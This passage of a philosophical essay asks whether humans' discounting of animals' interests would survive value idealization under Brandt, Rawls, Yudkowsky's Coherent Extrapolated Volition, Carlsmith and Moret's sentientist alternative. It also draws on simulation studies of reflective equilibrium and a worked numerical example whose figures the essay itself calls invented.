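These beliefs are inconsistent, so she has to give one up, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. If she gives up the first, her species discount disappears. If she gives up the third, she becomes a more deliberate speciesist than she was. She could also give up the second and look for another justification, perhaps in the human's relationships.

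The rule against using judgments from which one stands to gain could matter more, because every human gains from the belief that humans come first. A strict reading would leave hardly any judgments in favor of humans to weigh against the others, but most would remain if the rule applied only to people with an unusual stake, such as pig farmers. Rawls's own theory of justice doesn't cover animals, although he thought people owe them compassion.

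### Coherent extrapolated volition

Brandt and Rawls were describing how an individual should think. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004) proposes a goal for an extremely powerful AI, and that goal would have to combine the values of billions of people. The AI would model people's minds, predict what they would wish for if they were improved in certain ways, and act on the wishes they would then share.

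Some of the improvements resemble Brandt's. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew this, so box B is the one he wants in the relevant sense. The AI would also predict what Fred would think if he had longer to consider a problem or could reason better.

CEV also depends on what kind of people we wish we were. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would leave out his wish to kill Steve because the person he hopes to become would be horrified by it. This step could raise or lower the weight given to animals. It would remove the discount on animals' interests for a woman who is ashamed of it and wishes she cared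 about pigs as she cares about dogs, but strengthen it for a man who thinks that a good person puts his own kind first.

Yudkowsky adds that people should "grow up" further together, since nobody forms values in isolation. The AI would therefore predict how people would influence each other, and animals would have no part in that exchange. Influence can spread concern for animals, as it may have among the students in Schwitzgebel and colleagues' classes, but it can also spread contempt for animals.

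Finally, the AI would look for coherence, which depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The essay also suggests that preventing something should require less agreement than making something specific happen. This rule would make it easier to stop a cruel kind of farming than to redesign forests so that no animal had to eat another. But Yudkowsky became less sure of these rules while writing the essay, and came to treat them as features that a later system might adopt.

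The table lists the operations and what each could do to species discounting.

| Operation | Where it appears | How it could reduce the discount | How it could preserve the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding facts | Brandt, Railton, CEV | Vivid knowledge of animals' lives creates sympathy | People learn what pigs feel and still count it for less |
| Removing errors | All four | People drop beliefs they adopted to feel better about eating meat | The discount doesn't depend on any factual error |
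| Demanding consistency | Mainly Rawls | People decide that species matters no more than race | People keep the discount and give up the belief that conflicts with it |
| Letting people choose how they change | CEV | People wish they were impartial | People are proud of their loyalty to humans |
| Letting people influence each other | CEV | Concern for animals spreads | Belief in human superiority spreads |
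| Combining people | CEV | A minority that cares strongly gets its way | Most people agree on putting humans first |

### When procedures disagree

These procedures could leave the same person with different values, and someone has to decide which to trust. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines this problem. If there were an independent truth about what matters, we could prefer the procedure that was best at finding it, but many people appeal to idealized values because they doubt that such a truth exists. For them, the procedure determines which values are right, so they can't choose a procedure by checking whether it produces the right values.

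Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on him too. Reading it would give him more information, so a full-information account seems to require it. He might reasonably call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterward he would say it had opened his eyes. Order could also matter. Someone who watches a film about slaughterhouses and then reads Bernard Williams on loyalty to humanity might end up with different values from someone who reads Williams first, even though both end up knowing the same things.

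Having "full information" would also take a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why in terms ordinary people understand. This version insists that choosing a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a terrible mistake. It is far from obvious that Carlsmith should defer to it, even though it grew out of his own mind.

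Letting people choose their own idealization procedure may not settle which one to use, because their present views about procedures may conflict or be mistaken, like their other views. Asking which procedure they would choose after being idealized requires already knowing how to idealize them. Adding more checks doesn't solve this, because one can always ask whether a further check would have changed the result. Carlsmith concludes that people can't simply hand the question to an imaginary better self, and at some point have to decide what to care about.

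Different idealization procedures may still agree on a good deal. Perhaps almost any of them would lead people to condemn making hens miserable for slightly cheaper eggs, since the hens' suffering would count for something even if it counted for much less than human suffering. The procedures are much less likely to all agree on how much less. One might lead people to give a hen's pain half the weight of equal human pain, and another a hundredth.

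### Whose values the AI would idealize

CEV's extrapolation base is the people alive today. Animals are outside it, so the AI would protect them only as far as idealized humans wanted it to. Yudkowsky thought they might want this. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that might one day look like crimes, as slavery does now, and suggests that idealized humans could vote to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Moret (whose own proposal comes below) reports a similar view from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that human preferences already include animals' well-being and that it is hard to justify humans building an AI that cares more about animals than humans do.

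*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI website Arbital, gives Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving animals out. One reason is that people could be wrong to think that other mammals matter morally. If mammals do matter, idealized humans will discover this and act on it, but including mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent. Another is that extrapolated animals might want things that horrify us. They could outvote humanity and choose a world in which they rule over other suffering animals.

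The remaining reason is fairness between people. Each person gets a share of influence over the future, and those who care about animals can use some of their share to help them. Giving animals their own shares would favor these people over everyone else.

A small minority might be enough to protect animals, even if nearly everyone else still discounted their interests. If the AI multiplied the number of people on each side by how much they cared, 5 percent who opposed hurting animals with a strength of 20 would outweigh 95 percent who favored allowing it with a strength of 1, by 100 to 95. CEV doesn't specify this formula, but Arbital similarly argues that vegans needn't seize control of the AI. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else they wanted.

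Minority influence also has risks, because rules that give weight to strong feelings help animals only if the people with the strongest feelings are kind. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note accepting Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of negotiating between people's values. If negotiations fail under that scheme, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. If 1 percent of people sincerely wanted to torment everyone else, the others might have to give them almost anything to avoid a 1 percent chance of being tormented.

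Most people might also turn out to be selfish at heart. Yudkowsky considers a future in which 80 percent vote to let anyone create innocent, sentient beings and torture them, because the voters would lose nothing by it. In the essay, he calls this "a real possibility" and doesn't change CEV to exclude it, although a person with an off switch could inspect the result first. Arbital later described a further safeguard, a veto based on the idealized values of the people who contributed to the project. These checks would help animals only if the humans doing the checking cared about them.

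Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its standard of correctness is always what people would want. They would require AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful regardless of what anyone wanted. But an AI could meet all four requirements and still give a pig's pain no weight.

### Moret's alternative

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret imagines an AI that idealizes only men's values. If men thought for long enough under good conditions, they might want women's interests to count as much as their own. Hardly anyone would accept such an AI on that basis, because women would suffer if the prediction were wrong. The same goes for an AI that idealizes only the values of the head of the company that built it. Moret thinks CEV puts animals in the same position, but at greater risk, because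 humans already cause them immense suffering for the pleasure of eating them. That gives us less reason to trust what humans would want for animals.

Moret therefore proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would idealize the values of every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including any digital minds. The AI would count new beings only once they existed, because otherwise it might choose to create enormous numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and spend its time satisfying them.

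Moret mainly worries about suffering on an astronomical scale. A civilization that ignored nonhuman interests might spread wildlife to other planets or run vast simulations containing minds in pain. Under CEV, only human sympathy would prevent this, whereas Moret's proposal would also count the victims' wishes against it. Moret gives the same answer to the fear that extrapolated predators would want cruel things, since their prey would also be included and would object even more strongly.

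The comparison with men shows that it is dangerous to make one group's safety depend on another group's goodwill, but it is less helpful on how to idealize an animal. Unlike a woman left out of the men's procedure, a squirrel has no opinions about what it would like to know or become, so the AI's designers would have to supply much of what went into its extrapolated wishes. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt by asking what an ant would value if it had full information. Yudkowsky doubts that even human babies have enough in their minds to guide an extrapolation, and fears that idealizing them directly would turn them into something other than grown humans.

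Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that the AI would do this for both humans and animals. But the AI could address much of the concern more simply by counting an animal's interest in avoiding pain, without guessing what the animal would want if it were far more intelligent. It would still need a rule for weighing that interest, because insects far outnumber people, and if each possibly sentient insect had an equal vote, human wishes might hardly matter.

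Under CEV, the fate of animals may depend on whether the species discount survives idealization. That question matters less under Moret's proposal, because animals' own interests would count even if every idealized human discounted them. Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should definitely try it. A small error could be worse in a system designed to care about all sentient beings, for example if it created many digital minds and then failed to detect their pain. Campaigning for the proposal could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than CEV would.

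### Humans as the natural coalition

Some defenders of CEV say that the extrapolation base was meant to secure agreement among humans, not to list everyone who matters. Humans control what future AI will do, and they may fight over whose values it gets unless enough of them can accept the arrangement. Counting every living person equally is simple and includes everyone who could join that fight. Pigs can't build a rival AI or withdraw their support, so no agreement with them is needed. On this view, humans are the natural coalition, and anyone who cares about pigs can bring that concern into the agreement.

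This bargaining argument may show that a human-only base is the easiest to agree on, but not that the agreement is fair to those outside it. Slave owners could once have made a stable agreement among themselves because the slaves had too little power to prevent it, but that lack of power didn't justify ignoring them.

CEV's supporters don't apply the argument consistently either. Babies and members of uncontacted tribes can't disrupt an AI project, yet CEV includes them. Arbital's reasons are that ignoring powerless living people would be the act of a "jerk", that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offense, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first reason is moral, and Moret asks why it shouldn't extend to animals. The second also applies to animals, since they will be present in that future too. The third is a bargaining reason,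 and it would protect a baby only if someone powerful cared about her.

Strict bargaining might not even treat humans equally. A comment on Arbital's page points out that equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of most researchers, investors and regulators, who could hold out for more. If CEV's defenders insist on equality because it is fair, they are no longer relying on bargaining alone, and they need a reason to limit fairness to humans. They could answer that idealized humans are better placed to settle this than people are now, but leaving it to idealized humans is safe for animals only if they would reach the right answer before the AI did much harm.

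This matters only if someone builds an AI that idealizes values. Some people who worry about animals once expected developers to aim for something like CEV, and thought that extrapolated human values would probably include concern for all sentient beings. They now doubt that AI will be aligned this way. Companies instead train models on human feedback and written principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mentions the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings, but only as one of many values for Claude to weigh. How much such an AI would discount a pig's suffering might depend more on its trainers' attitudes than on what anyone would think after long reflection.

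## Which origin would make the preference more likely to last

Whether the preference for humans evolved or was learned doesn't settle whether it would survive idealization. An evolved preference may last because it is widely shared and harder to give up than a doctrine, or it may fade because it depends on signs of alliance that can change. A learned preference may fade along with the customs behind it, or it may last because the upbringing that instilled it also taught people how to reflect.

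### Whether a shared preference would cohere

Suppose natural selection gave everyone the same inclination to put humans first, and that inclination didn't rest on any factual belief. Learning more facts wouldn't remove it. CEV would then probably preserve it, because the AI would act on the wishes that people still shared after idealization.

Moret thinks idealized humans would probably care less about animals than one group of idealized humans would care about the people outside it. This is because people tend to show more consideration for those who are close and similar to them, and animals are further from people socially, emotionally and cognitively than other people are.

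A universal tendency can still lose its influence on what people believe. The moon looks larger near the horizon to almost everyone, but people who measure it stop believing it is larger there.

People can also share a disposition without sharing a goal. Nearly all parents favor their own children, so they compete when a good school has one place left. If people inherited a tendency to favor their own side, idealized Danes and Peruvians might disagree about whose interests come first. They would probably still agree to put both groups ahead of pigs, but only because CEV's extrapolation base includes only humans.

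Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a common starting point would lead people to agree about what makes a future good. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 meters but far apart after 100 miles. People today have done very little moral reflection, so their views could move much further apart as they do more. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximize happiness, might disagree about which experiences were best. Forethought concludes that shared human preferences are much too weak to lead everyone to the same view of the best future.

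That is a demanding standard, though. Idealized people could disagree about whether a human's interest counts for twice or 50 times as much as a pig's and still all put the human first. The essay gives more reason to doubt that they would agree on how much to discount animals' interests than to doubt that they would discount them at all.

Philosophers have also used computer simulations to study whether reflective equilibrium makes people's views converge. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) gave each of ten simulated agents a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Each agent then considered the cases one at a time. If an intuition about a case conflicted with the rule, the agent could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule or apply the rule more or less strictly.

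Every agent eventually reached an equilibrium, but agents with different starting rules rarely reached the same one. Agents with the same starting rule agreed more often but still tended to diverge, especially if they had many intuitions. Agreement was common only when Baumgaertner and Lassiter also gave them the same way of handling conflicts, the same order of cases and several other shared features.

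In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used a different model and found somewhat more agreement. Pairs of agents started with random views about seven statements, then adjusted them to fit a simple theory. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one possible final position that met the model's strictest standard, and in 648 of them (about a quarter) both agents reached the same one. In a larger set of comparisons, the share of pairs with compatible views rose from 7 to 31 percent. Agents who started with more similar views also tended to finish with more similar ones.

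So a common inheritance should make people's idealized values more alike, though probably not identical. But the agents in these simulations never talked to each other, whereas CEV would account for how people influence one another.

### If the cues of alliance change

A coalitional preference should be easier to shift. In a study by Kurzban and colleagues, students sorted people less by race after watching two racially mixed teams for a few minutes. If people favor humans because humans look like allies, having different allies might change whom they favor. For example, a shepherd who vividly imagined working with the same dogs all her life might stop seeing a human stranger as more of an ally than the dogs.

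But idealization wouldn't necessarily change these cues. It would give people more facts and better reasoning while leaving them with the same allies. CEV might even strengthen the cues, because everyone who helped people with an argument or changed their minds would be human.

Weaker loyalty to humanity might not help animals either. People who stopped seeing humanity as one side could fall back on loyalty to their nation or religion, and would then give foreigners less weight than before without giving pigs any more. Buchanan and Powell's theory gives more reason for hope, since it implies that people who reflect in safety should become more inclusive. But fear doesn't seem to be the reason people discount chickens' interests.

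People might also give up the preference because they recognized it as a bias. Jaquet thinks rational people would, but that some people are so attached to their speciesist beliefs that no argument would persuade them.

Rejecting a bias is also easier than getting rid of it. In the résumé experiment that Jaquet cites, companies that presented themselves as equal-opportunity employers discriminated as much as the others. An idealized woman could likewise reject speciesism and still feel a human's pain more strongly than a pig's. Whether the preference survived would then depend on whether the AI followed her principles or her feelings.

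### Whether a learned preference would fade

If the preference comes from doctrine and practice, it should weaken when they do. Someone who concludes that there is no God can't go on believing that God gave humans dominion. People who could buy meat grown without animals would have less need to persuade themselves that animals don't matter.

Even values that seem fundamental can change like this. Forethought gives the example of polygamy, which was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government put intense pressure on the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

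The Mormons changed because powerful outsiders objected. Many other groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing on their own behalf, but as Forethought points out, chickens can't do any of these things. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, even while attitudes to many human minorities improved. A preference that depends on custom may be easy to change, but new customs could strengthen it as well as weaken it.

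Arbitrary customs can also be very stable. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes norms as patterns of behavior, often arbitrary, that people maintain by showing approval and disapproval. For example, British drivers keep to the left, and learning that the French keep to the right gives them no reason to switch.

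If people rank humans above animals partly to avoid seeming odd to their neighbors, the ranking might last as long as they cared what their neighbors thought. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy might remove this motive because it excludes praise and shame, but CEV might leave it in place because it lets people influence each other.

Idealization also lacks one way societies normally lose a doctrine, where its believers die and their children don't take it up. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how today's values could last for a very long time, mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances this way, and suggests that moral progress may also depend on new generations.

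Wilks and colleagues found tentative evidence that generational change may already be weakening the preference for humans. But CEV would extend the thinking of people alive today, without replacing them with a new generation. A preference that would otherwise die out within a century could therefore survive idealization.

### How upbringing could shape reflection

People learn how to reflect from the same parents and teachers who tell them what to value. A boy who hears that reason raises humans above animals may also learn to trust calm argument and to dismiss pity for a pig as sentimental. When he later asks whether humans matter more, he will ignore the feeling most likely to change his mind. This would fit Caviola and Capraro's finding that Americans favored humans more when told to rely on reason.

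Anyone designing an idealization has to make choices that consistency and correct facts don't settle. Forethought lists several, including how much weight to give first intuitions relative to simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far reflection may take someone from their original views. Upbringing could influence all of these choices.

People may also decide in advance what reflection isn't allowed to change. Forethought compares this to politicians choosing advisers who share their outlook and asking them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. One of the essay's examples of a fixed assumption is "an overwhelming concern for the interests of biological humans."

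When a principle conflicts with a strong feeling, reflective equilibrium lets people revise either one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that such choices can lead people with the same starting point to different conclusions. Upbringing could determine which one they revise. Children taught always to trust strong moral feelings might grow up to keep the feeling that a child comes before a pig, and add an exception for humans to their principles.

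Reflection can protect an inherited preference in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes the philosopher David Lewis's view that people haven't reached a real equilibrium if their theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". This standard would protect any preference that people couldn't give up, wherever it came from.

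Upbringing can also give people the means to criticize what they were taught. Many societies that rank humans above animals also teach children to treat similar cases alike and to be suspicious of convenient conclusions. Singer's argument against speciesism relies on such standards.

The demand for simplicity could either weaken or preserve favoritism toward humans. Freivogel thinks this demand explains why the simulated agents came to agree more. A rule that similar interests count equally is simpler than the same rule with an exception for species, but "only humans count" is simple too. When Freivogel tried every possible set of starting views, each statement ended up in some agents' final positions and its opposite in others'. The statements had no content, so the result isn't evidence about animals in particular, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on starting views.

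### A worked example

Suppose a human's interest counts for 100 times as much as an animal's similar interest. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, this discount is 2, because 10² = 100. On this scale, we can add the effects of causes that multiply the discount.

In story A, evolved causes contribute 1.5 and learned causes 0.5. Evolved causes alone would make the human's interest count about 32 times as much, and learned causes multiply this by about 3. In story B, the two contributions are swapped.

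Let E be the evolved part and L the learned part, and suppose that idealization removes a fraction x of the first and y of the second. The remaining discount, still on the logarithmic scale, is

E(1 − x) + L(1 − y)

If idealization removes 20 percent of the evolved part and 80 percent of the learned part, story A leaves 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, or about 20 to 1, and story B leaves 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, or about 5 to 1. If the removal rates are reversed, story A leaves about 5 to 1 and story B about 20 to 1.

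| Change to the evolved part | Change to the learned part | Story A ends at | Story B ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 20% | Loses 80% | 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Loses 80% | Loses 20% | 5 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Loses 50% | Loses 50% | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Loses 20% | Gains 20% | 63 to 1 | 158 to 1 |

Whether people weigh human interests against animal interests at 20 to 1 or 5 to 1 could decide how they treat animals. If a way of keeping hens harmed the hens ten times as much as it benefited people, people would accept it at 20 to 1 but reject it at 5 to 1.

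The final ratio in story A is 10^(y − x) times the final ratio in story B. If x and y are equal, it makes no difference which story is true. Origin matters only through how much of each part idealization would remove. The last row of the table covers the case where reflection strengthens the learned part, as telling people to use reason may have done in the American experiments.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured them. The formula also assumes, like Jaquet's subtraction of credences, that the two parts work separately. That assumption fails if culture directs an evolved disposition, as the flexible view holds. People who stopped feeling loyal to any group would then have no use for a doctrine about which group was theirs, and removing either part could remove nearly all of the discount.

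### Beliefs and attachments

How much of the preference would survive idealization depends partly on whether it is a belief, which evidence might refute, or a basic attachment, which contains no claim to refute. Either origin could produce either kind of preference, so we can't infer from the fact that a preference evolved whether evidence could change it. Tribalism, which Jaquet thinks evolved, includes the moral belief that outsiders count for less. People can also learn attachments, such as love of a particular country.

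Adults seem to have both the belief and the attachment. Participants in Topolski and colleagues' study mostly appealed to the greater value of human life, which is a belief, while the species-relativism that Caviola and colleagues found suggests an attachment. If idealization refuted the belief but left the attachment intact, the preference would shrink but not disappear.

Correcting a moral belief might also fail to change what someone does. Forethought considers the possibility that there are moral truths that don't depend on human feelings. If believing such a truth always motivated people, they might avoid learning any that would require them to give something up. If believing it didn't always motivate them, they could come to believe that pigs matter as much as humans and carry on as before, much as some people believe they should give to charity and don't.

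### Family, race and sugar

Evolved partiality toward relatives would probably survive idealization, because most people are glad to have it. Forethought illustrates this kind of attachment with the example of buying your partner a birthday present. After countless years of reflection, you might be unable to justify giving your partner's interests special importance and decide to spend the money on someone else. Most people would probably still buy the present.

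In that case, partiality lasts because people refuse to defer to their idealized selves. Forethought suspects that many people would find such a self undesirably alien, or would expect reflection to leave their views unchanged. If people feel the same way about loyalty to humanity, an AI that followed their idealized values could take away something they wanted to keep. Partiality to family differs in that each family favors different people. Combining everyone's values could therefore cancel these loyalties out, whereas favoritism toward humans would have everyone in CEV's extrapolation base favoring the same group.

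Racism may have evolved roots too. Jaquet traces it to tribalism and cites experiments in which white American three-year-olds preferred white faces and Taiwanese toddlers preferred Taiwanese faces. Young children's racial attitudes also tend not to match what their parents teach them. Racism has not disappeared, but many people who grew up with it have rejected it and are ashamed of what remains, which suggests that an evolved root does not make a preference permanent.

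People who gave up racist views had help, often from members of other races, in correcting false beliefs. A speciesist may have no such belief to correct, and animals can't argue with him. Idealization would therefore probably remove more of people's racism than of their speciesism, even if both came from the same tendency.

The taste for sugar probably evolved because sweet foods were good sources of energy when food was scarce. Learning this doesn't make chocolate taste worse. But hardly anyone treats the pleasure of eating chocolate as proof that they should eat more, and people who care about their health often decide against eating it.

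Favoritism toward humans could end up the same way. Idealized people might always be more distressed to see a man drown than to see a dog drown, but not let this feeling decide how farms treat pigs. An inherited feeling could then last indefinitely but have little influence on the world people would choose.

People are mostly proud of their loyalty to family, ashamed of racism and untroubled by liking sugar, although all three may have evolved roots. So whether a preference would last probably depends more on whether people endorse it than on whether it evolved. Researchers could test whether people would endorse favoritism toward humans after learning its cause. They could tell some participants that it comes from tribalism, others that it comes from religious teaching, and others that it comes from wanting to eat meat without guilt. They could then ask them all how they weigh human and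 animal interests, and whether they would take a pill that removed any bias toward humans.

### Editing one's own dispositions

No such pill exists. People can change their preferences only clumsily, for example by finding new friends, reading different things or meditating. Forethought expects that people will probably be able to choose their beliefs and preferences much more precisely in the future, perhaps by altering their brains. If so, an evolved preference might be no harder to remove than a learned one, and each person in the worked example could choose x and y for themselves.

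Some people would use this ability to make a preference permanent. Forethought imagines someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire, so he has no wish to undo the choice. Someone could make loyalty to humanity or concern for pigs permanent in the same way.

Others might do this under pressure. Forethought thinks a community might push members to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever views the community condemns. In a community that saw sympathy for animals as a betrayal of humanity, people might fix their discount at 100 to 1 before thinking much about it.

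Whether people reflected before or after editing themselves could then matter more than where the preference came from. Edits made after long reflection would preserve what people had concluded, but edits made first might prevent later reflection from changing anything.

CEV could avoid part of this problem because, as Moret explains, the AI would change models of people's minds rather than the people themselves. It could compare what a woman would want if she edited herself immediately with what she would want if she waited. But its designers would still have to use the values they have now to decide which of the two it should follow.
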